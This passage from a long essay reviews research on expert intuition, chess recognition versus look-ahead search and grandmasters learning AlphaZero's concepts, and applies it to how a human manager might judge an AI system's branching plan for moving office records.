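Asking what would change if one obstacle were removed can also mislead, at least in this simple form. If two obstacles block the same shortcut, removing only one leaves the best route unchanged, so neither seems to matter. Suppose, similarly, that the office keeps two backup copies of its records. Losing one wouldn't change the plan, so a manager who considers each copy separately might leave both out, even though losing both would change the plan completely. A person simplifying a plan should therefore also ask what happens if several things go wrong together.

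### Taking the first action that fits

Klein's fire commanders seemed to combine several of these shortcuts. *Decision Making in Action* describes a commander who arrives at a four-storey apartment building and sees through a basement window that the laundry chute is on fire. He sends his crew to the first and second floors to put the fire out from above. The crew report that it has spread past the second floor, and he sees smoke coming from under the roof. He calls for a second unit, stops the attempt to put out the fire and orders a room-by-room search. The fire destroys the inside of the building, but the crew get everyone out.

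Klein calls this a *recognition-primed decision*. When the commander recognizes a kind of situation, he also knows which goals are realistic, which signs to watch, what should happen next and what people usually do. If the fire does something he did not expect, as it did here, he may have misjudged the situation and needs to look again.

If an expert has time, he imagines carrying out the usual action. He goes ahead if it seems to work, changes it if he foresees a problem, and turns to another action only if he can't fix the first. For example, a team fighting a forest fire planned to move its crews along one road. A staff member pointed out that a slight change in the wind could bring the fire across it. The team closed that road and used a less convenient one, without listing the strengths and weaknesses of each.

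Someone who decides this way follows one branch of the tree and tries a second only if the first fails. He is looking for an action that works, not necessarily the best one. Klein and his co-workers classified decisions, mostly difficult ones, from several kinds of work to see how often people decided this way instead of comparing options side by side.

| Who made the decisions | Decisions | Share based on recognition |
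|---|---|---|
| City fire commanders | 156 | 80% |
| Expert fire commanders, second study | 48 | 58% |
| Novice fire commanders, second study | 33 | 46% |
| Forest-fire teams | 110 | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

If anything, these shares are too low, because the researchers counted a decision as a comparison whenever they saw any sign that the person had weighed two options. The 80 per cent in the first row is not quite comparable with the rest because that study also included trivial decisions.

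Klein takes the figures to show that people with less experience compare options more often, but the support for that is thin. In the second study, the experts relied on recognition in about 28 of 48 decisions and the novices in about 15 of 33, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance. The tank platoon leaders were cadets in their first ten days of training, yet they made 42 per cent of their decisions by recognition. People evidently take the first action that comes to mind whether or not they have the experience to make it a good one. The figures don't measure how well the decisions turned out.

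Klein himself recommends comparing options for some tasks, such as predicting what an enemy will do. A planner who settles on the first plausible prediction may miss the most dangerous one, which he most needs to know about. Someone reviewing a plan for faults has much the same problem. If he recognizes the plan as a familiar, sensible kind, he can quickly decide that it will probably work, but this does little to show him how it could fail.

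### How doctors shorten a chain of causes

*Decision Making in Action* also includes the case of a banker who woke one night with agonizing pain in the left side of his face. A hospital doctor suspected stress. A dentist replaced two fillings, and a second dental specialist did a root canal, but the attacks grew worse. Finally, a neurologist diagnosed trigeminal neuralgia, a nerve disorder, within five minutes, and the drug he prescribed ended the pain within two weeks.

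Henny Boshuizen and Henk Schmidt, who study medical education, have proposed an explanation for how doctors learn to diagnose quickly. Medical students learn long chains of biological causes. In a severe infection, for example, the body's response makes blood vessels widen and leak, so blood pressure falls and the organs receive too little oxygen. Boshuizen and Schmidt propose that as doctors gain experience with patients, they begin to connect the signs directly with a clinical concept such as septic shock, and the chain of causes becomes part of that concept. Doctors can still go through the chain if a case doesn't fit.

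The banker's case is consistent with this but can't test it, because the neurologist may have seen the same complaint many times and never needed the biology. The case also suggests that such knowledge can be narrow. The doctors and dentists who failed were experienced too, but each seems to have looked for the kind of problem they usually treated.

### What a person can get back

Some compression is reversible. A manager who says "move the files" can list the steps again if someone asks, just as a chess player can go from the label of a chunk to its pieces. Other kinds lose information permanently. If she only counted the failures, she can't work out later which stages failed. She also can't recover the cases behind a general feeling that a plan is safe. So it helps to record each result, even if the plan depends only on how many stages failed.

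A person may also fill a gap without noticing. Late in the memory test, Chase and Simon's players, especially the master, often seemed to work out where pieces ought to be instead of remembering where they were. This works quite well in chess, since, as De Groot pointed out, people could get more than 44 per cent of the pieces right by setting up an average position from master games. In template theory, slots can similarly have default values, which stand for whatever is usually there.

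The same thing could happen to a reviewer with a written plan. If every records move she has seen included a backup before the final switch, she may assume that this one does too. The chess experiments didn't test this, and unlike the players, a reviewer can look back at the page. But she has a reason to look only if she doubts her memory. Asking her to point to the backup step would show whether the plan includes one.

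### Learning an unfamiliar idea in stages

These shortcuts all depend on knowledge that takes years to build. A common estimate is that a grandmaster knows about 50,000 chunks, though Gobet gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 for experts, and the figures are extrapolated from a computer model. At eight seconds each, a person could learn 50,000 chunks in about 111 hours, far less than the ten years that chess players are supposed to need. Most of the time must go into other things, such as relearning forgotten chunks or coming across the right positions. Gobet adds that players must also learn templates and suitable actions, and connect them with the chunks.

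The early part of this learning can be quick. *In search of templates* followed two people who knew almost nothing about chess as they practised memorizing positions over fifteen sessions. Their recall and the size of their chunks grew quickly at first and then more slowly.

*Draft/WIP*, an informal forum post on working memory and intellectual progress, applies the idea of chunks to learning difficult concepts. A person can form a new concept only from parts she can keep in mind together, and the post puts the limit at four to seven parts. A concept with five unfamiliar parts takes up five places in working memory at first, but only one once she has learned it. Nobody could therefore grasp an idea with 30 parts until somebody found a way to express it with fewer.

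If each new concept could join at most seven others, a learner could group the 30 parts into five intermediate concepts and then join those into the whole idea, for a total of six concepts in two stages. If the limit were four, she would need eight intermediate concepts, then two larger ones, then the whole idea, for a total of eleven concepts in three stages. Lowering the limit by just three would nearly double the number of concepts she has to learn to understand the idea.

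This is a conjecture, as the post says. The post also suggests that writing things down might raise the limit to about ten, but describes that number as a guess. The two chess learners do not test the conjecture, because their chunks could have grown gradually for other reasons. Halford's work suggests that the conjecture could fail if the 30 parts all affect one another, because a learner then couldn't study them in separate groups.

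The conjecture is also hard to test. If someone learns a twelve-part idea in one go, a defender of the conjecture can always say that the learner already knew some of the parts as a unit. A fair test would have to count each learner's chunks beforehand, perhaps from the pauses in their recall, as Chase and Simon did. Researchers could then give people ideas with more parts than the supposed limit, teach half of the people the intermediate concepts first, and allow both groups the same total time. If the conjecture is right, the learners without the intermediate concepts will either fail or learn a simpler idea than the one they were taught.

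## Do experts look further ahead, or see more at a glance?

A manager who has handled twenty records moves could judge a new plan well because she recognizes it, or because she follows its consequences further than a beginner would. Chess researchers have argued since the 1940s about which of these better explains skill. The best recent evidence comes from a much simpler game. People who practised it learned to look about one move further ahead and overlooked less of what was already on the board. The two changes contributed about equally to their improvement.

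### What players say and where they look

Researchers use the term "search" for looking ahead in chess. As *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* describes it, a player thinks of some possible moves, imagines each one with the opponent's replies and her own answers, judges the resulting positions, and then chooses. A player who relies on recognition instead sees a familiar arrangement of pieces, and a good move comes to mind with it.

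De Groot first tested whether stronger chess players search differently from weaker ones by asking them to think aloud while they chose a move in a given position. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that he found no difference. He found one only when he tested the players' memory for positions, which made recognition a more popular explanation of expertise than search. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1* quotes Simon and Chase's version of the recognition explanation: "the patterns that masters perceive will suggest good moves to them".

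But even de Groot's weaker players were very good. The psychologist Dennis Holding pointed out that most of the comparisons were between grandmasters and candidate masters, who are about 600 points above the average player on the Elo scale of playing strength. (A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64 per cent.) According to *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, later studies that included weaker players consistently found that stronger players search more. In some of the research, though, international masters and grandmasters searched much less than masters.

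The choice of positions may explain some of this disagreement. Campitelli and Gobet used very complex positions and found that stronger players searched considerably deeper and considered more positions. The totals were sometimes ten times those in earlier research. They concluded that experts adapt to the task, and rely mostly on recognition when a position is simple or time is short.

Kuperwajs and colleagues also mention a compromise from a 1991 book on expertise, in which players progress from novice to expert through better search and then to grandmaster through better recognition. This would explain why de Groot found no difference among players who were all already strong, and why some grandmasters searched less than masters. But if experts search only as much as a position requires, easy positions could produce the same pattern even if grandmasters can search further than anyone else.

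Eye movements provide more direct evidence for recognition. *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* describes an experiment by Charness and colleagues in which experts and intermediate players (with average ratings of 2238 and 1786) looked for White's best move. Within their first five glances, the experts were already looking more often at the pieces that mattered for that move. In a later analysis of the first ten seconds, Reingold and Charness found that experts soon changed from short glances to longer ones, while intermediate players continued with short ones. They interpret the change as the point where a player has taken in the position and starts to solve the problem. The experts evidently began with recognition but still had to solve the problem afterwards.

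### Taking away the time to think

*The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* examines the results of a top grandmaster who played about half a dozen other grandmasters at once. His rated skill was only slightly lower than in tournaments, where he had far more time for each move. If skill depended mainly on search, the lack of time should have made him much worse, so the result suggests that much of his skill came from recognition. But this is only one player, and someone who examines positions quickly may still look several moves ahead in a few seconds.

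Other researchers tried to disrupt search without affecting recognition by asking players to choose moves under time pressure or while counting backwards. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that both affected experts more than novices, as we would expect if experts normally search more. This reasoning holds only if recognition does not rely on working memory, but counting backwards could also make a player forget which patterns she has just noticed.

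Online chess gives a different result. In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues examined two positions common on the website Lichess, with over 12,000 moves from each. Time limits ranged from one minute per player for the whole game to fifteen minutes plus ten seconds per move. Searching deeper led to a better move in one position but did not change the best move in the other.

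In the position that rewarded search, players chose better moves in slower games, and the weaker players gained the most. Stronger players already chose good moves in the fastest games, so they had less room to improve. They may also have searched faster, so their smaller gain doesn't show that they searched less. Players on the site choose their own time limits, so those in slow games may differ from those in fast games in ways their ratings don't capture.

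### A model of a player

Chess is so complicated that researchers have struggled to predict an individual player's moves, while most laboratory tasks are too short for anyone to plan far ahead. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) uses a game between these extremes. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions.

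Their computer model of a player begins with a quick score for any position:

score = Σ weight × (own patterns − opponent's patterns)

It counts pairs, rows of three and completed rows of four, and gives some credit for pieces near the centre. Pairs and threes count only if there is room to complete the row. The weights differ for the player who moves next, because she can complete a row of three at once, while her opponent has to wait and might be blocked.

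Before each choice, the model drops some patterns at random, to imitate lapses of attention. It then searches as follows:

1. Score the position after every legal move, with a small random error in each score.
2. Discard any move that scores much worse than the best one.
3. Go to the end of the line in which both players make their best moves so far, and repeat the first two steps from there.
4. Update the earlier scores, on the assumption that each player will choose the move that is best for them.
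5. Stop with a fixed probability, or return to step 3.

The model then plays the move with the highest value. Very occasionally, it skips the search and moves at random.

Suppose Black has two promising moves, with scores of 2.3 and 1.8. The model first examines White's replies to the higher-scoring move and finds three, which would give Black scores of 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2. White would pick the first, so Black's move is now worth only 0.3. The other move, at 1.8, is now better, so the model examines it next.

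Planning depth is the length of the line of best moves when the search stops. It counts both players' moves, so a depth of six means three moves each. It describes only that line. There are about 1.4 billion sequences of six moves from an empty board, and a player with a depth of six has considered almost none of them.

### Does the model describe what people do?

van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model to 40 people who played one another without a time limit. It correctly predicted 41 per cent of the moves that the researchers had held back for testing. On a half-full board, a random guess would be right about 6 per cent of the time. They compared it with 22 alternatives and found that the model needed the pattern scores, the search and the lapses of attention to predict people's moves well.

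The model did less well on new tasks. When another 40 people had to choose between two moves in difficult positions, it predicted 59 per cent of their choices, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But when 30 observers who knew the game watched short sequences of moves, they could tell the model from real players only 55 per cent of the time.

A model could match people's choices even if they don't search, so the researchers also examined response times and eye movements. They added a rule that ends the search when searching further is unlikely to change the decision, and used the resulting tree to predict how long each move would take. The correlation with people's actual times averaged 0.35, so the predictions explained some of the variation but left nearly nine-tenths of it unexplained.

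The eye movements matched the model better. A camera tracked where ten people looked as they played, and the researchers compared this with the empty squares the model visited in its search. The average correlation was 0.54. It depended partly on branches that occasionally reached seven moves deep, so people weren't just looking at the squares where they might move next. This is probably the study's best evidence that people look ahead.

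### What improved with practice

In the learning experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents in five sessions, no more than two days apart. Their playing strength rose by 90 Elo points, enough for the average player to score about 63 per cent against her earlier self. The researchers estimated how much of the gain came from each of three changes.

| Source of the gain | Elo points |
|---|---|
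| Deeper planning | +36 (± 11) |
| Fewer overlooked patterns | +46 (± 12) |
| Less accurate weights for the patterns | −6.6 (± 3.5) |
| Sum of these parts | about +75 |
| Measured gain | +90 (± 26) |

The parts leave about 15 points of the total unexplained. That gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the total, so it may be noise. People could also have improved in ways the three measures miss, since the measures together explained only 57 per cent of the variation in playing strength. The margins of error are too wide to tell whether planning or attention contributed more.

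Planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move over the whole experiment. People played faster in the later sessions, so longer thinking time doesn't explain the increase.

To test whether this happens outside a laboratory, the researchers worked with Peak, a company whose app includes a version of the game. They picked 1,000 users at random from those who had played at least 100 games and compared their play in successive blocks of 20 games. Between the first block and the last, planning depth rose by about 0.9 moves and users overlooked fewer patterns.

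The app users also got better at weighing the patterns, but the laboratory participants did not. The app users had started out worse at it, so they had more to learn. People who keep playing a game for 100 rounds may be the ones who are improving at it, so the average user could well have learned less.

### What a depth of five means

The model fits individual players best with a depth of four to six moves. This is more than the players reported, and van Opheusden and colleagues warn against assuming that a person plans each of those moves equally concretely. The random errors in the scores add up along a line, so the model's plan is in effect definite for the first few moves and loose for the later ones.

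The estimate is also high because the model stops at random and often continues after its decision has settled. People are better at knowing when to stop. When the researchers added the rule for stopping early, the estimated depth fell. They couldn't tell from people's moves how strict this rule should be, so the true depth is uncertain. But depth increased with practice under a range of versions of the rule, so the increase is more reliable than any particular estimate of depth.

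They also tested the measure by having thirty people play games with 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Planning depth was about 0.6 moves greater at 20 seconds than at 5, as expected if the measure reflects how much a person thinks. However, people didn't play any better with more time, even though the computer opponents were no stronger. The time limit only changed how long the opponents appeared to think.

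According to the model, people overlooked more patterns with 20 seconds per move, by about four percentage points, which may have cancelled the benefit of their deeper search. A rough calculation supports this. If depth and attention affected playing strength as much here as in the learning experiment, the extra depth would add about 22 Elo points and the extra overlooked patterns would subtract about 39.

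It's strange that people overlooked more when they had more time. Their minds may have wandered, or holding a longer line of moves in mind may have left less working memory for the current board. The experiment didn't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that planning more is not enough to make someone play better.

### Recognition that makes search faster

van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that recognition and search improve together. They showed board positions for ten seconds to 19 people who had finished the learning experiment and 19 who had never played, then asked them to rebuild each position. The practised players were better at reproducing the particular patterns that the model uses to score positions. On the researchers' account, practice sharpens a player's perception of these patterns, so she can judge more positions in the same time and therefore search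 deeper.

A player who searches every line equally has to get much faster to look one move further ahead. If she considers two moves at each point, she has to judge 30 positions to reach a depth of four and 62 to reach a depth of five. She would have to work about twice as fast to gain the one move that people gained over five sessions. A player who concentrates on the most promising line could gain it with a smaller increase in speed.

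Supporters of recognition had already argued that it aids search. One reply to Holding, whose theory of chess skill emphasized search, was titled *Pattern recognition makes search possible*. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* suggests that templates help a player search by making up for details that fade from her mental image of the board. Both sides therefore accept that experts recognize patterns and look ahead, but they disagree about how much each contributes.

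Better recognition could also appear in the model as deeper search. Suppose a player has two rows of three, each missing a different square, and her opponent can't win at once. The opponent can block only one row, so the player will win with the other. An experienced player may recognize this double threat immediately. The model counts it as two rows of three, and detects the win only by searching ahead to the block and the winning move. If practice taught people to recognize double threats, the model's estimate of how far they look ahead would probably increase.

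van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out patterns missing from their model. They did check that the method could tell greater depth from changes in the weights of the patterns it includes, and they found the same improvements with other versions of the model. They have no evidence that missing patterns explain the result, but the possibility is hard to dismiss, because the model has only a handful of patterns.

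In *Searching for answers*, a brief response, Gobet and Waters (2023) accept that players searched deeper as they became more skilled, and describe the game as relatively simple. A chess grandmaster may know tens of thousands of chunks, but this game has few patterns to learn, so recognition has much less chance to make a difference. Van Opheusden and colleagues themselves expect that experts in chess or Go also benefit from knowing features a beginner wouldn't notice.

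The practised players had spent only about three and a half hours playing the computer over the five sessions, so they were hardly experts by the standards of chess. The experiment shows how beginners become competent, but it can't show what separates a grandmaster from a master. Its results fit the proposal that search matters most in the early stages.

### Thinking longer where it pays

A skilled player may also be better at choosing when to search. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested this with over 12 million games from Lichess. For each position, they used the chess program Stockfish to find the move that looks best at first glance and the best move after a deep search. They then calculated

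benefit of thinking = chance of winning after the best move − chance of winning after the first-glance move

These chances ignore the time left on the clock. If both searches lead to the same move, the benefit is zero. In one of their examples, capturing a pawn with the queen looks best for Black, but it moves the queen away from Black's king and lets White sacrifice a rook and force checkmate. A deeper search finds that Black can save the game by offering to exchange queens instead.

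Players took longer over positions where thinking was more useful. When the benefit of thinking rose from zero to 0.4, the average move took about 0.7 seconds longer in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds longer in ten-minute games. This relationship was stronger among better players at every time limit, though Russek and colleagues call the difference modest. The difference remained when they replaced the first-glance move with the choice of a program trained to imitate weaker players, so it wasn't just a result of Stockfish playing more like an expert.

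A player can't know the benefit of thinking until she has done it, so Russek and colleagues also estimated how much she could expect to gain, given how uncertain the value of each move was. This estimate predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Players spent longer on uncertain positions even when their first choice was right. The researchers don't claim to know how players manage this, but a strong player presumably recognizes that a position is dangerous before she has worked out why, which would also help her decide when to search.

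Similarly, someone reviewing the office's plan would spend less time on steps that will probably be fine either way, and more on those where a closer look could change her verdict. An export that the staff can repeat may need only a glance, while the final switch to the new system deserves longer. Chess players learn which positions need more thought by playing thousands of games, each with a result within the hour. A manager who has seen only a few moves to a new system, and heard about the lost records months later, has had much less chance to learn which steps need more thought.

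## What happens when the plan is unfamiliar even to an expert?

A manager who has handled twenty records moves has learned from moves that were mostly alike. If an AI system proposes a plan unlike any of them, she may recognize few of the steps and have no reliable estimate of where they lead. Experiments with chess players give some idea of how much unfamiliarity hurts an expert's performance, and they also suggest that a plan that looks familiar can cause more trouble than one that looks strange.

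### Outside a player's own openings

The first moves of a chess game, called the opening, shape the positions that follow, and serious players specialize in a few openings. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, used this specialization to separate knowledge of particular positions from general skill. Expert players recalled positions and solved problems from their own openings and from others. The players were about equally strong but had different specialties, so a problem could be familiar to one player and unfamiliar to another just as good.

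In their own openings, players performed about as well as players one standard deviation above them in general skill. By convention, a standard deviation in chess ratings is 200 Elo points, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76 per cent.

In their own openings, the players also searched fewer lines and looked further ahead along each than they did elsewhere. This is presumably because a player who doesn't recognize the good moves has to compare more moves. But a reviewer who looks only a short way along many branches of an unfamiliar plan won't find a fault in its last stage.

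An unfamiliar chess opening has the same pieces and many of the same patterns as a familiar one, so an entirely new kind of plan might lower an expert's performance by more than one standard deviation. Experts' advantage can disappear on tasks that don't involve chess. Bilalić, Langner and colleagues (2010), in *Mechanisms and Neural Basis of Object and Pattern Recognition*, found that chess experts beat novices at a visual search task involving chess but not at one unrelated to chess.

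The 2008 paper also concludes that general problem-solving strategies are unlikely to be much use to future experts. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it compared what players already knew and didn't try to teach them a strategy. A short lesson in working backwards helped Johnson's bargainers a great deal, although their game had only three rounds.

### A familiar solution that hides a better one

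Suppose some of the office's records come out garbled. Running the conversion again has always fixed this, so the manager thinks of it immediately. Rerunning it would work this time too, but changing one setting in the new system would be quicker and safer. She may never think of the setting because she already has a fix that works.

A familiar solution can keep people from finding a better one. Psychologists call this the *Einstellung effect*, from a German word for a mental set. In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet measured it with chess problems that had a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one. The familiar solution kept even experts from finding the better one and reduced their performance to about the level of players three standard deviations (600 Elo points) weaker, roughly the gap between a candidate master and an average player.

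This drop is three times as large as the advantage players had in their own openings, but the two figures come from different tests, and the researchers designed the second set of problems to mislead. Real plans may seldom contain such a tempting wrong answer. Still, a reviewer may stop looking after recognizing a workable answer, but has a reason to continue if nothing in the plan is familiar.

*Inflexibility of experts* also reports that the effect was weaker in stronger players. So experience gives people familiar answers that keep them from seeing other ones, but the most experienced people are also better at looking beyond those answers.

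### Experts in part of their job

Similar limits appear outside chess. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying mistakes in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders and others whose intuition served them well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to work out when each of them was right.

Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill that covers only some of a professional's tasks, and they think most expertise is like this. An auditor may be good at judging accounts receivable, the money that customers owe a firm, and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein give no figures for these differences, and hail may be harder to predict, so the examples don't measure how much skill is lost from one task to another.

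A comparison of video gamers with non-gamers, described on the website Memory Key, is closer to a test of transfer. The gamers were better at a driving game, but no better at tracking several moving objects or finding hidden pictures. Doing a second task at the same time also disrupted the gamers' driving less than the non-gamers', but disrupted the other two tasks equally for both groups. Practice seems to have freed the gamers' attention only in the kind of task they had practised. However, the groups may also have differed in ways unrelated to practice.

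### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Kahneman and Klein agree with Herbert Simon that skilled intuition is recognition. Two conditions follow from this:

1. The situation must contain cues that are reliably related to what happens next, or to how well an action works.
2. The person must have had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is quick and clear.

In one study, a group of nurses could tell that newborn babies were developing dangerous infections before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers asked them about particular cases, the nurses described a range of signs, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Even a skilled nurse who had worked only with adults could therefore have misread those few.

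The first condition can hold even when outcomes are uncertain. Poker players can't know which cards will come, but good bets still win more often, so players can learn to recognize them. By contrast, Kahneman and Klein believe that almost no public information predicts the price of an individual stock, so practice can't teach a trader to foresee it.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early twentieth-century doctor often had a feeling that patients were about to develop typhoid. He infected them by examining their tongues with unwashed hands, so every case seemed to confirm his skill.

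Confidence is a poor guide to whether the two conditions are met. In the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, but he felt just as sure about later candidates.

### A plan whose results take months

If the office manager feels strongly that a proposed plan will work, she can apply the first condition by asking what she could see today that would distinguish a plan that works from one that doesn't. For the export, there are probably good signs, such as whether the number of exported records matches the number in the old system. There may be no good sign of whether the staff will still be using the new system properly in two years. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's research on long-term political forecasts, in which experienced experts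 did no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

She should then count how many results she has seen. Suppose she starts a move every three months, and missing records come to light nine months after the start. She will have started two more moves in the same way before she learns how the first one went, and after five years she will have started 20 and know the results of 18. If one move in ten loses records for good, she should have seen about two losses by then, but there is a 15 per cent chance (0.9^18) that she has seen none.

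The results must also show her what went wrong. If she learns only that records are missing, the fault could be in any of the four stages. If she counted the records after each stage, she would get feedback the same day, and 80 results over the 20 moves. She might then develop good intuition about exports and conversions while her intuition about the whole plan remained unreliable.

A reviewer's decisions also limit what she learns. If she rejects every plan that looks odd, she never finds out whether any of them would have worked. Her record will look fine as long as the plans she approves succeed, even if she has turned down better ones.

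Finally, she has to ask whether the new plan is similar enough to the ones she learned from. She can learn little from eighteen department-by-department moves about a plan that runs the old and new systems side by side for a year. If the new plan is too different, her feeling about it won't be reliable, even if she got excellent feedback on the earlier moves.

### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

Chess is an unusually good place to test whether experts can learn plans that no human taught them. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and now plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in the program that were missing from human chess and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current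 or former world champions.

The researchers started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, since the difference might reflect something the program had learned late. They then compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. For each idea, or "concept", they looked for a list of numbers, v, that met this condition:

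v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

z⁺ₜ is the activity inside the program's neural network at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the activity at the same step of a worse line. Multiplying either by v gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. The condition requires the chosen line to score at least as high as the worse line at every step. They reversed the condition for plans that avoid something. Among the lists that met the condition, they picked the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero and so keeps the concept simple.

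Most of the candidate concepts were no use for teaching. The researchers removed 97.6 per cent by testing them on earlier versions of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final one. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because those concepts fitted human games too well, which would leave fewer than 20 out of 1,000 candidates.

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn push left Black's king exposed. Four moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. Without the pawn push, White would be losing. A reviewer who saw this plan without the later moves might well cross out the detour as a wasted step.

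### What did the grandmasters learn?

Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
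|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(Schut and colleagues give the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 points, which would fit seven out of 16.)

All four improved, but the first gave nearly half of the extra correct answers and the fourth solved only one more puzzle. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3, if each concept counts as one observation. The gain could still be statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

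The more serious gap is that Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group for the grandmasters. When they taught earlier versions of AlphaZero, they trained some on positions chosen for a concept and others on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The versions that studied a concept also got better at random positions, so part of what they learned was general. Similarly, the grandmasters may have learned only that the answer would probably be a strange-looking move.

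Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that top players already look for unusual ideas and so are less likely to need the hint. That is plausible, though the player who solved none of the first 12 puzzles may have needed it. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so the researchers could also have tested each player on another's puzzles. If scores had risen just as much on concepts the player had never studied, what the player learned would have been general.

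The study also doesn't show that the grandmasters formed new chunks. The test measured only which moves players chose after long analysis, not what they could recognize quickly or recall. A player could have done better by searching more patiently in a new direction. The paper describes no later test of whether the improvement lasted. The researchers say it isn't immediately clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common, so a player may have had no single idea to store.

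The grandmasters' comments suggest that they could follow AlphaZero's plans once they saw them. One called an idea "very nice" but "hard to spot". This is encouraging evidence that the best experts can learn from a few worked examples, at least when the concepts were selected for being teachable. It is much weaker evidence of how well an ordinary manager could follow an AI system's plan for her records.

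### Can experts reason from principles instead?

An expert who doesn't recognize a plan can still think it through slowly. Kahneman and Klein count noticing that a situation is abnormal as part of real expertise, and they cite accounts of doctors who realize that a case fits no familiar category and deliberately search for the cause. That search might involve returning to the chain of biological causes, which Boshuizen and Schmidt propose doctors can do. The chess specialists also adapted by considering more moves outside their own openings.

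None of this shows that slow reasoning makes up for a lack of familiarity. The specialists still did worse on unfamiliar problems. The four grandmasters spent a long time on each puzzle but found AlphaZero's move in only a quarter of them before seeing its solutions. The researchers had picked those puzzles for ideas that are rare in human play, so the grandmasters would probably do better on new positions in general. Some of their other moves may also have been nearly as good as AlphaZero's.

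How well an expert can judge an unfamiliar plan also depends on which principles they use. Many chess principles summarize experience, such as "don't give up your queen for less valuable pieces". AlphaZero's plans often went against them, so a player who relied on them would have rejected the right move. The rules of the game, however, apply to every plan. Similarly, "move one department at a time" summarizes what has worked in the past, while "a field with room for 20 characters can't store 30" is true however the departments are moved. An expert can trust principles that are always true much more than summaries of experience when judging an unfamiliar plan, but working through a whole plan that way takes far longer.

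An expert also has to realize that she needs to slow down. Kahneman and Klein think experts are much better at noticing something odd than at noticing that their own confidence has no basis. In Kahneman's first study with Amos Tversky, experienced statisticians, including two textbook authors, gave poor answers about how many people an experiment needed, because they relied on intuition even though they knew the rules for working it out. An expert may therefore stop to think when a plan looks odd, but not when it looks ordinary and differs in one important detail.

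Klein's "premortem" is a way to make people slow down whether or not a plan looks odd. Team members imagine that their plan has failed disastrously, and each spends two minutes writing down why. Kahneman and Klein base the method on research showing that people come up with more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain. They don't report how often the longer list includes the fault that would have made the plan fail.

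## Is it easier to check a plan than to make one?

A person who could not have thought of a plan may still be able to judge it. Many proposals for supervising advanced AI systems depend on this, because the systems may come to plan better than the people who supervise them. Checking a branching plan usually takes less work than making one, but it can still take more work than any reviewer will do, and some faults don't appear in the written plan.

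### Fifteen decisions instead of millions

The manager could have written 14,348,907 different plans for the office's four-stage move. If an AI system proposes one, it has already picked an action for every situation, so a reviewer has only 15 decisions to check.

This comparison exaggerates the advantage, because a planner who works backwards needs only 259 three-way choices. But that is still about 17 times the 15 decisions the reviewer checks, and the gap widens as plans get longer. With ten stages, the planner makes about 12 million choices and the reviewer checks 1,023 decisions.

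But the reviewer's work grows too, roughly doubling with each added stage. At a minute per decision, a ten-stage plan takes 17 hours to check. A twenty-stage plan has 1,048,575 decisions, which would take two years to check without a break. A reviewer can avoid most of this work if the plan follows a simple rule that she can judge as a whole, but not every plan does.

Many familiar examples of easy checking involve no branches. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* mentions sudoku puzzles, which take a long time to solve but which anyone can check quickly. A sudoku has one answer, and checking it only requires confirming that each row, column and box follows the rules. A branching plan has a different course of action for each way events may turn out, and a mistake in any branch can make the plan fail.

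Checking that a plan is the best available still takes most of the work of making one. If the proposed plan hands every stage to a contractor, all 15 decisions may be sound, but the staff might be able to do the same job for half the price.

### Branches that nobody wrote down

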